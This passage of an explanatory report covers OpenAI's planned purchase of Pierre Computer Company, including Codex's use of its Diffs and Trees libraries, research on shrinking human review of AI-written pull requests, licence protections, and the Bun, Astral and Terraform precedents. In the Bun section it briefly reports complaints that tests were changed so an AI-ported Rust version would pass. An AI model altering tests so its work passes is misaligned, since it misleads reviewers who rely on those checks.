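The Codex app is the best-documented product that uses Pierre's libraries. When OpenAI announced the purchase, it wrote that anyone who had browsed files or reviewed a change in the app had already used Trees and Diffs. Sexton told Syntax in May 2026 that the desktop app contained Diffs and that preview versions had included Trees for some time. Codex may also have helped inspire Diffs. DeMarzi recalled that Thornton had found the diffs poor in a coding tool, apparently Codex, that was still a web app.

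Codex probably didn't use Highlights. It included Diffs by May, months before Pierre Computer Company published its first tests of Highlights, so Codex's syntax colours most likely came from Shiki, the default highlighter. OpenAI could have switched to Highlights in October, but in its announcement it describes Highlights only as a recent release.

It is also unclear whether people can edit code inside a diff in Codex. OpenAI praised Edit mode and Highlights as other work by Pierre, separately from the libraries Codex uses now.

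### One task in Codex

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Ona, which provides cloud workspaces where agents can keep working for hours or days. In that announcement, OpenAI described the user's part in a Codex task: check progress, give direction, make decisions and review results. Suppose someone asks Codex to fix the tax bug in `price.js` and add a test. The task might go like this:

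| Step | What happens | Pierre library the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user writes that the program should print 25, not 20.25 | None |
| Work | Codex corrects line 3 of `price.js`, creates `price.test.js` and runs the test | None |
| Progress | The user reads Codex's messages and may give new directions | None |
| Browsing | The user opens the file list and finds the new test | Trees |
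| Review | The user compares the old and new line 3 and reads the test | Diffs |
| Decision | The user approves the result or asks for another change, which starts the cycle again | Possibly Diffs |
| Saving | Git records the approved change as a commit | None |

Diffs can place an app's accept and reject buttons next to a change, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether Codex uses Diffs this way.

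More than 5 million people used Codex each week in June, according to OpenAI, about five times as many as earlier in the year. Not all of them see the libraries, because some use Codex for research or analysis and some programmers run it in a terminal instead of the app.

### Claude, Cursor and other coding tools

There is less evidence that other companies' products use the libraries. Sexton told Syntax that Diffs was in the desktop app for Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Bos also mentioned OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and Conductor, an app for running several agents at once. DeMarzi supported the claim about OpenCode. OpenCode uses SolidJS, an alternative to React for which Pierre has no components, but the plain JavaScript underneath Diffs also works with SolidJS.

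It is unclear whether Cursor, an AI code editor, uses Diffs. The show notes for the Syntax episode list it with Claude and Codex among the tools adopting Diffs, but in the interview Sexton mentioned Cursor only as an example of an editor with accept and reject buttons.

| Product | Library | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Codex app | Trees and Diffs | OpenAI and Pierre's engineers |
| Claude desktop app | Diffs | Sexton |
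| OpenCode | Diffs | Bos and DeMarzi |
| Conductor | Not specified | Bos |
| Cursor | Diffs | Show notes only |

Only the first row is based on a statement by the product's maker. Licence notices could help check the others. DepScope lists Diffs under the Apache 2.0 licence, which requires anyone who distributes the code to include a copy of the licence. Desktop apps usually do this in a list of third-party software. If the list in Claude or Cursor named `@pierre/diffs`, that would confirm that the app uses it. A missing entry would be weaker evidence that the app doesn't, because companies sometimes leave packages out by mistake.

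### Add-ons for GitHub, Pi and OpenCode

Independent programmers have also added Pierre's libraries to tools made by others. In *Pierre for GitHub*, clemg describes an extension for Chrome and Firefox that replaces GitHub's diff and file list with Diffs and Trees. Like better-diff, it uses the reader's GitHub login, so it works with private repositories. Readers can still comment on lines and mark files as viewed, and they can switch back to GitHub's own display from a bar at the top.

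Pi is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal, which can't display a web page. The add-on described in Pkg Stats' *pi-extension-diffs* therefore opens a separate window when the user types `/diffs`. The user can then pick a commit, see which files it changed, and open them in tabs. The add-on loads its 10 MB viewer in a hidden window at startup, presumably to avoid a wait later.

Pkg Stats' *@tanvesh01/pierre-diffs* describes another Pi add-on, which changes how the agent's edits look. Its developer calls it "Pierre-themed", which could mean it borrows only Pierre's colours. ecosyste.ms' *npmjs.org "diffs" keyword* lists an OpenCode plugin that uses Diffs to show changes in a browser.

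All of these seem to be small projects. The OpenCode plugin had three stars on GitHub, and clemg's extension had four commits.

### Downloads and stars

Downloads of the diff library grew about 350-fold between November 2025 and June 2026:

| Date | Package | Downloads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | `@pierre/precision-diffs` (the old name) | 5,300 a week | Socket |
| Spring 2026 | `@pierre/diffs` 1.1.5 | 1,973,057 a month, or about 460,000 a week | Ecosyste.ms |
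| Late April 2026 | `@pierre/diffs` 1.1.20 | 1,128,655 a week | DepScope |
| 18 June 2026 | `@pierre/diffs` 1.2.11 | 1,858,950 a week | DepScope |

The June figure is from more than four months before OpenAI's announcement, so it can't show whether developers have since moved away.

Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a library. Many companies build and test their software automatically, and each build may download every package again. A project with 100 such builds a day would add 700 downloads a week, so about 2,700 such projects could account for the whole June figure. Downloads can also undercount the users of a desktop app. Its maker downloads Diffs while building the app and ships it inside the app to every user, so a million users may add no npm downloads.

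Trees has no comparable figure. In April, DepScope gave it a popularity score of 0 out of 20, compared with 17 for Diffs, but Trees had been on npm for only about five weeks.

Pierre's GitHub repository had 4,907 stars and 133 forks on 2 June 2026, according to ecosyste.ms. GitHub's fork count includes copies that programmers make just to suggest a correction, so it doesn't show how many groups were developing their own versions. Both counts cover the whole repository, which holds several libraries, so they don't show which of them people were interested in.

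### More changes for each reviewer

Review tools matter more as agents write more code, because somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

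The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This helps separate the effect of AI from changes that affected the whole company, although developers chose when to start.

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate of AI's effect in He et al. is smaller, an increase of about 46%. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

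The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. The change is easier to see if the company's figures are scaled to 100 pull requests at the start:

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 |
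| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Without a human review | 11 | 99 |

On these rough figures, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

Quality didn't suddenly fall. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored pull request, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, so its output probably rose more than it would at most firms.

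Other research also points to less human review, though AI isn't always clearly the cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. The gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may explain it.

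The review rate fell below 30% for what the researchers call fleet operators, apparently developers who run many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that combined human and AI work had no review or comment from anyone but their author.

He and colleagues did not test Pierre's tools, but their figures suggest that a faster review page would have solved only a small part of this company's problem. The median pull request in April 2026 had 61 lines, which any review page can show easily. Reviewers mainly had too many changes to read and judge. Features such as Edit mode might save them more time than fast scrolling, because a reviewer could correct a small mistake without sending the change back to the author. CodeView would help with the occasional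 very large change.

### If OpenAI controls the library

If the purchase closes, Anthropic would depend on a direct competitor for part of the screen where Claude's users review code. OpenAI couldn't switch off existing copies of Diffs, because the library runs inside the app, but it would control future official versions. It could prioritize bugs that affect Codex, reject other companies' proposed changes, or build new features only for its own app.

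Competitors could also lose a source of help. Sexton told Syntax that many companies adopted the libraries because Pierre had built them for those companies' specific needs, and DeMarzi liked learning from other firms' problems. Anthropic's engineers may be less willing to explain their plans to OpenAI employees.

The quickest protection is to pin the library, which means fixing the exact version an app uses. In a project's `package.json`, the difference is one character:

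```
"@pierre/diffs": "^1.2.11"
"@pierre/diffs": "1.2.11"
```

The first line accepts any later version below 2.0, and the second accepts only 1.2.11. A separate lockfile can also set the exact versions of the packages that Diffs needs. A cautious company would keep its own copies of all these packages and read the changes in each new version before installing it, which takes little work at first.

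Staying on an old version gets harder over time. DepScope counted 56 versions of Diffs in late April and 81 by 18 June, about one new version every two days. An app still on April's version 1.1.20 would lack CodeView, Edit mode and support for Highlights. Its developers would also have to fix any problems that new browser versions caused. The licence allows them to do this in their own copy.

How hard Diffs is to replace depends on what an app uses it for. A company could probably build a simple viewer for small changes within days by combining jsdiff and Shiki, which Diffs uses by default. It could keep its users' comments, because the app already stores them.

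CodeView's scrolling and Edit mode would be much harder to reproduce, as would a file list that handles huge projects. By May, Sexton had spent about four months on Trees and DeMarzi about five on Diffs. But coding agents can shorten such work. Sexton's first version of Trees took about 500 milliseconds to load Linux's 93,000 files. About a month later, after agents had tried many changes and measured each one, Trees could load Android's 1.5 million files in roughly 350 milliseconds.

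Anthropic has its own coding agents and plenty of engineers, so it could probably replace Diffs in a few months. A small company would have to give up more of its other work to do that, and would probably do better to pin Diffs to one version and update it only after checking the changes.

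## What OpenAI announced and what its promise covers

OpenAI has promised to keep Pierre's projects open source. Even without that promise, the licence of Diffs and Trees gives their users rights that a new owner can't take back. A company that uses Diffs could pin it, replace it or do nothing, and the best choice depends on what OpenAI does with Pierre's code after the purchase.

### Terms and status

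OpenAI didn't disclose a price. Pierre had raised about $24 million from investors, according to *收购Pierre、挖角Anthropic，OpenAI切入微软编程腹地*, an analysis by 吕 (2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The amount raised is weak evidence of what a buyer would pay.

The purchase can close only after the companies meet the usual conditions, including approval from regulators, which OpenAI doesn't name. In the United States, companies generally have to report a purchase in advance only if it is worth more than about $130 million, and then normally wait 30 days. The condition could be a sign that the price is above that, but companies also use such wording as boilerplate. If OpenAI reported the deal on the day of the announcement, a 30-day wait would have ended on 4 December.

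*OpenAI moves deeper into software infrastructure with Pierre acquisition plan* (Hsiao, 2026) still described the deal as subject to approvals on 5 November. There is no known announcement of a closing since then. Some headlines, including Slashdot's *OpenAI Acquires Pierre Computer to Supercharge Codex* (2026), presented the purchase as complete, but OpenAI is only a prospective buyer until one of the companies confirms the closing.

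### Pando and the plans for Pierre's team

Two days before the announcement, OpenAI had described Pando, the system that stores its own engineers' code. *This Week in Source Control* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains how it works. When a programmer or agent pushes new commits to a shared repository, Git bundles the data into a packfile. Pando stores every packfile unchanged and separately records which commit each branch now points to. Two pushes compete only if they update the same branch, so a thousand agents on a thousand branches don't have to wait for each other. The tradeoff is that someone reading several branches at once may see them as they were at slightly different moments.

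Unlike an ordinary Git server, Pando answers a download request with a list of links, and the engineer's computer fetches the packfiles from a nearby cache, which has the right file more than 99% of the time. OpenAI reports that the median push now takes nearly 80% less time, and that Pando serves nearly a petabyte of Git data a day, or about 11 GB a second.

Other companies face the same surge in code. Nesbitt cites GitHub figures of 1.4 billion commits received in April 2026 and 7.4 billion in September. 吕 argues that Pando lets OpenAI take in that much code, that Pierre adds storage and review, and that Codex is where people and agents would use both. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't said whether it will combine Pando with Code Storage, Pierre's paid Git hosting for other companies' apps.

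OpenAI's plans for the team are vague. Deutscher reports that Pierre's staff will help OpenAI "ship new products and platforms". Jornal 24 Horas' *OpenAI encaminha compra da Pierre Computer, startup rival do GitHub* (2026), citing the news site Axios, reports that about 15 developers would move to OpenAI and that Code Storage would become part of Codex from 2027. OpenAI's announcement includes neither the number of developers nor the date. It also doesn't include how many of these people would keep working on Diffs and Trees, which matters to anyone who relies on those tools.

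### The promise to developers

OpenAI's promise about the libraries is one sentence long. In the Japanese edition of the announcement, OpenAI writes that Pierre's open-source projects (in translation) "will continue to be released as open source, and we will keep contributing". Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company, Maker of Codex's Trees and Diffs* (2026) has nearly the same wording, that the projects "will remain open-source" and OpenAI will continue to contribute to them.

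This promise is firmer than what OpenAI wrote in March 2026 about Astral, which makes tools for the Python language. OpenAI (2026) said that it "plans to support" Astral's open-source products, and the programmer Simon Willison noticed that Astral's founder emphasized open source more than OpenAI did.

Still, the sentence about Pierre has no end date, licence name or list of projects. Diffs and Trees are surely covered, and Highlights probably is too, since OpenAI praises it in the same announcement. But Pierre presented Words only afterwards, so OpenAI could reasonably say that it had promised nothing about a library that wasn't yet public.

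A promise in a company announcement is also not normally a contract with the software's users, so a developer who built a product on Diffs would probably struggle to enforce it in court. OpenAI's main reason to keep the promise would be its reputation among programmers, whom it wants as Codex customers.

### The promise to Code Storage customers

Code Storage customers got a different promise, that they can continue to use the service after the closing while OpenAI works on bringing its features into Codex. OpenAI doesn't say whether it will keep Code Storage as a separate product once that work is finished or tell customers to move to Codex. It also doesn't promise to keep the current prices or accept new customers.

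These customers depend on OpenAI more than the users of the libraries do. An app that uses Diffs has its own copy, but Code Storage runs on Pierre's servers, so if OpenAI switched it off, customers' apps could no longer save code there. OpenAI would also hold these customers' code, and it may compete with them. Amp, one of the customers Pierre names, makes a coding agent.

Git makes it easier to leave, because a full copy of a repository includes its history. But a customer may have millions of repositories, and copying 10 million at 100 a second would take about 28 hours. The customer would also have to rewrite every part of its app that uses Pierre's API. Before the deal closes, customers who want more certainty could ask for a minimum notice period in their contracts.

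### The licences

Pierre declares an Apache 2.0 licence for Diffs in the package's data on npm, as it did under the library's old name.

| Package | Licence | Where the licence appears |
|---|---|---|
| `@pierre/diffs` | Apache 2.0 | Package data on npm |
| `@pierre/precision-diffs` (the old name) | Apache 2.0 | Ecosyste.ms |
| `@pierre/trees` | Apache 2.0 | DepScope, April 2026 |
| `@pierre/highlights` | Unconfirmed | |
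| `@pierre/words` | Unconfirmed | |

The declaration only names the licence, and the full terms belong in a licence file. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms listed several standard files for Pierre's repository, including a contributing guide and a security policy, but no licence file at the top level. This may not be a problem, because a repository with several packages may keep a licence in each package's folder.

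Highlights and Words need more care. Their benchmark code is in Pierre's public repository, but code that anyone can read isn't automatically open source. Without a licence, copyright law generally forbids others to copy or change it. Apache 2.0 would be the obvious choice for both, and a developer can check what Pierre has declared with one command:

```
npm view @pierre/highlights license
```

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence, so a startup could change how Diffs draws comments and sell the result as part of a closed-source app without publishing its own code or paying Pierre. It would have to give its customers a copy of the licence, keep Pierre's copyright notices in any source code it distributes, and mark the files it changed. If the package includes a `NOTICE` file, the startup would also have to pass on the credits in it.

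The licence also covers patents. Anyone who contributes code to Diffs gives its users permission to use any of the contributor's patents that the code would otherwise infringe. A user who sues somebody claiming that Diffs infringes a patent loses that permission. Diffs comes without a warranty, so if a bug hides a changed line and a reviewer approves a harmful change, Pierre normally owes nothing.

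The licence is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", so anyone who follows its terms can use a released version permanently, no matter who owns Pierre.

### Four things OpenAI could do

The licence and the promise protect against different things:

| OpenAI's decision | What the licence prevents | What only the promise prevents | What neither prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close future versions | Taking back released versions | Closing later versions | A stricter open-source licence |
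| Stop maintaining the code | Nothing | A complete stop | A much slower pace |
| Build new features only into Codex | Nothing | Nothing, on a literal reading | Features that only Codex has |
| Refuse outside contributions | Nothing | Nothing | The refusal |

Closing future versions would be a case of relicensing, which means offering code on new terms. OpenAI could release Diffs 2.0 under a licence that bans competing products. The last Apache version would stay free, and OpenAI would find it hard even to remove that version from npm. Under npm's rules, the owner of a package more than 72 hours old can delete it only if no other public package depends on it, it has a single maintainer and it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Diffs had 1.9 million in a week in June. (npm belongs to GitHub, so a rival of OpenAI enforces these rules.)

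The promise rules out a closed Diffs 2.0 but not every change of licence. OpenAI could, for example, move Diffs to the AGPL, an open-source licence that requires companies to share their source code with the people who use a modified program over a network. Many companies avoid the AGPL, and OpenAI could sell them exceptions while keeping Diffs open source.

The Apache licence doesn't oblige anyone to fix bugs. OpenAI's pledge to keep contributing rules out abandoning the projects, but one small correction a year would literally satisfy it. If OpenAI released a new version of Diffs every two months instead of about every two days, apps could wait weeks for a fix after a browser update broke their scrolling.

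The third decision in the table is probably the most likely, because it fits OpenAI's stated plans. If Pierre's team finished its planned syntax-tree diffs at OpenAI and put them only into Codex, OpenAI would still have kept its promise, because Diffs would remain open source and OpenAI could still contribute bug fixes to it. For a reformatted import, Codex's users would see one new name, while Claude's users would still see six changed rows. Anthropic could add the same feature to its own copy of Diffs, but it would have to write the code itself.

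An open-source project can also refuse outside contributions. SQLite, a database found on nearly every phone, is free for anyone to use for any purpose, but its developers generally don't accept code from strangers. If OpenAI did the same with Diffs, a company that had fixed a bug would have to reapply its fix after each update or hope that OpenAI fixed the bug separately.

### Who owns the code and the names

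Pierre normally owns the copyright in code its employees write at work, and OpenAI would gain control of that copyright by buying the company. Outside contributors keep the copyright in what they contribute unless they sign it away. Under Apache 2.0, anything they deliberately submit to the project comes under the same licence by default.

This gives contributors less of a veto than they might expect. If an outsider wrote 200 lines of Edit mode, OpenAI could include them in a closed version without asking, as long as it kept the required notices. Under a licence such as the GPL, which requires distributed modified versions to stay open, OpenAI would have to get the contributor's consent or replace the lines.

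Some companies ask contributors to sign an agreement that gives the company wider rights to their code than the project's license does. If Pierre does, its contributing guide is the natural place to mention it. Such an agreement would matter more under the GPL than under Apache 2.0, which already allows closed versions.

The licence doesn't include the right to use Pierre's names, except to say where the code came from. Someone could describe a product as "based on Diffs by Pierre" but probably couldn't call it "Pierre Diffs". The words "diffs" and "trees" alone are so ordinary that a company would have trouble stopping others from using them for this kind of software.

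Control of the npm names depends on accounts, not trademark law. Only people whom Pierre has authorised can publish under `@pierre`. The Diffs readme marks its publishing instructions "Applicable to the Pierre team only", and Pierre had five registered maintainers for the package in June. After the closing, OpenAI would control what appears under that name, and apps that accept new versions automatically would install code that OpenAI had released.

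### What a fork would keep and lose

If OpenAI took Diffs in a direction that its users disliked, they could start a fork, an independent continuation of the project from a copy of its code. It would begin with almost everything except the people and the name:

| A fork keeps | A fork loses |
|---|---|
| The code of every Apache version | The `@pierre` name on npm |
| The history in the public repository | Control of diffs.com and Pierre's other websites |
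| The right to sell the code or change it | Pierre's engineers, unless they leave OpenAI |
| Later fixes, while Pierre's versions stay under Apache 2.0 | Later fixes, if OpenAI closes them |

Losing the npm name is a smaller problem than it looks. If a group called its fork `@example/diffs`, an app could switch by changing one line in its `package.json`:

```
"@pierre/diffs": "npm:@example/diffs@1.3.0"
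```

The rest of the app would still refer to `@pierre/diffs`, and npm would install the fork in its place. But nobody would get the fork automatically, so the group would have to persuade every app maker to add that line.

Publishing a copy of Diffs takes minutes, but maintaining a fork is harder, because someone has to follow changes in browsers, investigate bug reports and decide which of OpenAI's updates to take. Pkg Stats' *ahmed-precision-diffs* describes an npm package with the same introduction as Pierre's own, apparently an outsider's copy of Diffs. The package is at version 1.3.0, and there is no sign of a community around it.

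Companies could share the cost of maintaining a fork. If Anthropic, OpenCode and a few others each assigned one engineer to a common fork, they would have a small team. They would first need to agree that OpenAI's version had become a problem. While OpenAI keeps publishing useful fixes, a fork would mostly duplicate its work, so the threat of a fork may do more good than an actual one.

### Words and other activity since the announcement

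Pierre has continued to release software, including Words, its library for displaying chatbot answers as they arrive. An answer that arrives in pieces can stop partway through its Markdown formatting. For example, `**careful**` produces "careful" in bold, but if the page has received only `**care`, the closing asterisks may or may not follow. A basic program shows the raw asterisks, then rereads the whole answer when the next piece arrives and replaces them.

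Words updates the answer as the text comes in and can treat unfinished formatting as if it were complete. Markdown lets an author write `[Pierre][pierre]` in the first paragraph and give the address at the end, so Words goes back and turns the earlier text into a link when the address arrives. Like Highlights, it is written in WebAssembly Text and produces HTML directly. Developers can replace parts of that HTML with their own, for example to add an icon to every heading.

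Pierre Computer Company compared Words with other Markdown libraries on 16 November:

| Measurement | Words | Other library |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of turning a 5.4 KiB code review into HTML | 449.2 MiB/s | 26.1 MiB/s (markdown-it) |
| Memory kept after streaming the review with coloured code | 0.5 MB | 11 MB (Streamdown) |
| Download with 148 programming languages | 253.6 KB | 1,057.8 KB (Streamdown) |

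The speed differences matter little for one short answer. At 26.1 MiB a second, markdown-it would still convert the review in a fifth of a millisecond. In the streaming test, the review arrived in about 22 pieces. Words took roughly half a millisecond for each piece and Streamdown about three, both easily short enough to fit within a single frame. The memory savings are more useful, particularly in an app that keeps many long conversations open. The download figures slightly overstate Words' advantage, since Streamdown fetches languages only when a page needs them.

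Pierre publishes the test code, which makes the results easier to check. But it ran the browser tests on a version with uncommitted changes, so the commit it cites doesn't exactly match the program it measured.

Highlights also gained languages in the second half of November, so Pierre's engineers kept working after OpenAI announced the deal. This doesn't show whether OpenAI will keep its promise, though, because the two companies were to stay separate until the deal closed, and Pierre's managers presumably still decided what to release.

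Before the announcement, Pierre released new versions of Diffs often, and the repository had 63 open issues at the start of June. Later activity can be compared with that baseline. If releases become rare after the closing and unanswered bug reports pile up, OpenAI is probably putting its effort elsewhere. How many pull requests from outsiders OpenAI merges would show whether it still wants their help.

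### Reactions

Most early commentary focused on GitHub rather than on file lists or diffs. Deutscher reports that observers saw the purchase as a move against GitHub. 吕 similarly argues that GitHub designed its limits and review process for people who commit a few times a day, and that agents working in parallel now strain them. Cursor and Entire, a company started by GitHub's former chief executive Thomas Dohmke, are pursuing the same market. But 吕 also points out that OpenAI hasn't announced a direct competitor to GitHub and talks about building on developers' existing Git workflows.

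The news site The Tech Buzz, which Slashdot quotes at length, takes the most favourable view. It argues that Pierre gains computing power, access to OpenAI's latest models and a way to reach far more developers. It also expects Codex to get better at understanding old code and finding bugs. The point about reach is fair, because millions of people use Codex. The expectation about bugs seems mistaken, because Diffs and Trees display code and don't analyse it. Pierre's team could build features that analyse code at OpenAI, but they would be new products.

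Deutscher, 吕 and Slashdot don't quote any critics of the deal or developers whose apps depend on the libraries. These developers have had little to react to so far, since their apps work as before and the licence hasn't changed. They would have more reason for concern if OpenAI completed the purchase and the next big feature of Diffs appeared only in Codex.

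## What happened to other open-source tools bought by AI companies

Anthropic has owned the open-source tool Bun since December 2025, so we can compare what it promised with what it has done in the year since. OpenAI made a similar promise about Astral's Python tools in March 2026. In an older case from outside AI, the company that made Terraform changed the tool's licence, and users started a fork.

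### Bun's promises after a year

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, like the older and more common Node.js. It also installs packages, runs tests and bundles a program's files for release. On 2 December 2025 Bun announced that Anthropic had acquired it. The purchase was already complete, unlike OpenAI's purchase of Pierre. Bun had raised $26 million and had no revenue, but it had enough money left to operate for more than four years.

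Anthropic promised that Bun would "remain open source and MIT-licensed". The MIT licence is permissive, like Apache 2.0. Bun's own announcement went further:

| What Bun promised | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| To keep the MIT licence | Version 1.4, released in August, still had it |
| To keep the same team | Hard to check from outside |
| To develop Bun in public on GitHub | The code stayed public, but a huge change went in with little notice |
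| To keep improving compatibility with Node.js | Version 1.4 added 1,517 of Node.js's own tests |
| To "ship faster" | Fewer releases, but probably more fixes |

The licence and the Node.js figure come from the release notes, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026). Ten people signed the post about Bun 1.3, and five signed the one about 1.4, including four who had signed the earlier post. This doesn't show that anyone left, because a byline doesn't necessarily list the whole team.

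Bun released 31 numbered versions in the eleven months before the deal and 15 in the year after it, according to its list of releases. The average time between releases rose from about 11 days to 24. The longest gap was 100 days, between version 1.3.14 in May and 1.4 in August.

But the releases got bigger. Excluding 1.4, the average number of fixes rose from about 75 to about 100 among releases that stated one. Version 1.4 fixed more than 2,900 issues compared with 1.3, and only about half of those appear in the totals for the versions in between. So users waited longer for each release but seem to have got more fixes over the year.

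Outsiders can still contribute. The notes for Bun 1.4 thank about 90 GitHub accounts, though some belong to staff. The list doesn't show how many proposals the project turned down. Even before the deal, the account with the most merged pull requests over several months was a bot running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### The port from Zig to Rust

Bun made no promises about its programming language. Jarred Sumner, Bun's founder, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release the same memory twice, it can crash. Rust's compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

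In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Bun's team had planned to prevent such bugs with stricter coding rules in Zig. A manual rewrite in Rust would have taken three engineers about a year and stopped all other work on Bun. Sumner decided to spend a week testing whether an unreleased Anthropic model could do it instead. After a few days, many of Bun's tests were passing, and Sumner went from thinking "this is worth trying" to "I'm going to merge this".

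To outsiders, the decision looked rather different:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late April | A branch with the port appears on GitHub |
| 5 May | Sumner writes that "we haven't committed to rewriting" |
| 14 May | Sumner merges the port into Bun's main branch |
| 17 June | Claude Code starts using the Rust version |
| 8 July | Sumner publishes a full explanation |
| 20 August | Bun 1.4 becomes the first stable version in Rust |

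The first three dates come from heise's *AI Porting*, which also quotes a post by Sumner estimating a "very high chance" that the team would throw the code away. The code was merged into Bun nine days later. Sumner may well have meant the estimate, since the tests were going better than expected. But Sumner describes no public proposal or vote, and the full explanation came eight weeks after the merge, so users had little chance to influence the work, though they could watch it.

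The port was careful in some ways. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to 64 copies worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so the team could run the same ones on both versions. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, although heise mentions complaints that it changed some so the Rust version would pass.

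In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig and was glad to see Bun leave it, objects to relying on those tests. Kelley asks how tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code could be good enough for a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed. Sumner did read much of the new code alongside the old, but not all of it.

So far the results are better than you would expect from Kelley's argument. Sumner counted 19 new bugs from the port, all since fixed, and 128 old ones that Bun 1.4 no longer has. These are the team's own figures, but there is some outside evidence. Prisma, which hosts apps that pause when nobody is using them, had found that the Zig version treated dead database connections as live after a pause, so new queries waited forever. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled the same failures "perfectly", and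 Prisma launched a public beta on it.

In July, Willison found Bun 1.4.0 inside a copy of Claude Code, a month before the stable release. Other developers could already install a test version, so Anthropic wasn't keeping the code to itself. Anthropic also took the risk of being first to run the new version on millions of computers.

Bun used to give the Zig Software Foundation $60,000 a year, and Kelley writes that the donation stopped without notice after the purchase. Before the port, Bun had its own fork of Zig, which compiled Bun four times as fast. Bun didn't plan to offer this improvement to Zig, which bans AI-written contributions. A Zig developer gave other reasons for not accepting it.

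Anthropic and Bun kept their promise about the licence but replaced nearly all of the code. OpenAI could do the same with Diffs, for example by rewriting its scrolling or dropping an interface that other apps rely on. Pinning their current version of Diffs would give those apps time to adjust. heise recommended pinning to cautious Bun users, who could stay on 1.3.14, the last version written in Zig.

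### Astral's tools and the worry about uv

OpenAI announced on 19 March 2026 that it would buy Astral, whose best-known tool, uv, installs Python packages and keeps each project's packages separate. Astral also makes Ruff, which checks and formats code, and ty, which finds code that uses the wrong type of data. OpenAI said the deal needed regulatory approval and that Astral's team would join the Codex team after closing.

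When OpenAI announced the deal, developers could use uv under either the MIT or the Apache 2.0 licence, and Ruff and ty under MIT. OpenAI promised to support the tools but didn't name a licence. Astral's founder, Charlie Marsh, wrote in Astral's post that the team would "keep building in the open, alongside our community". Both companies wrote this when the deal had not yet closed, so their statements show what they intended but not whether OpenAI later changed the pace of releases or turned outside contributors away.

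Python developers reacted more strongly than Pierre's users have so far, probably because more people depend on Astral's tools. Astral counted hundreds of millions of downloads a month, and Willison (2026) called uv, ruff and ty "increasingly load-bearing" in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*. On the Python community's forum, a commenter discussing OpenAI's plan questioned whether Python should depend on tools from companies that "can just be bought". In another thread there, *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, someone offered to help fund and develop a fork.

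Others focused on how hard uv would be to replace. One commenter on OpenAI's announcement argued that much of its speed comes from storing each package once and linking it into every project that needs it, which Python's standard installer, pip, could also do. Another pointed out that rival tools such as Poetry could reuse parts of uv's code, which its licence allows. Developers worried about Diffs can also reuse just its parser or scrolling code without forking the whole library.

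### How Terraform stopped being open source

HashiCorp's Terraform lets engineers describe servers and networks in text files and then creates them on a cloud service. It came out in 2014 under the Mozilla Public License (MPL), an open-source licence that requires anyone who distributes changed versions of the licensed files to share the source code of those files.

On 10 August 2023 HashiCorp announced that it would release new versions under the Business Source License. Anyone can read and change code under this licence, but HashiCorp's terms forbid using it in products that compete with its own. The restriction ends after four years, when each version goes back to the MPL. HashiCorp complained that other companies were making money from its work without contributing enough.

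After the change, most companies could still install new versions for free, because they used Terraform to manage their own servers. But firms such as Spacelift and env0, which sold services built on Terraform, could no longer safely use new versions. They still had every version up to 1.5 under the MPL, but HashiCorp promised security fixes for those versions only until the end of 2023, less than five months away.

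These firms and others started a fork, which became OpenTofu, and the Linux Foundation agreed to host it in September. The first stable version came out on 10 January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement. The costs were considerable:

- **Staff:** Four companies pledged the equivalent of 18 full-time engineers for five years. At $200,000 per engineer per year, that would be $18 million.
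- **Downloads:** Terraform needs a separate plugin for each cloud service. HashiCorp restricted its plugin registry to Terraform users, so OpenTofu had to build its own.
- **Legal risk:** In April 2024 HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of copying code from a version under the new licence. OpenTofu replied that the code came from an older MPL version.
- **Compatibility:** The two programs have drifted apart. OpenTofu can encrypt its record of a company's servers, for example, and Terraform can't read the encrypted record.

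OpenTofu has survived, so the old licence did protect users. But the protection worked because several companies would have lost their main business without a fork.

HashiCorp was independent when it changed the licence, and IBM didn't complete its purchase until February 2025. Staying independent therefore wouldn't have guaranteed that Pierre's libraries stayed open. Pierre had investors to repay, as Bun did, and might eventually have closed its code to make money. Sumner defended the sale of Bun with a similar argument, writing that "investors eventually need a return".

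### How Pierre compares

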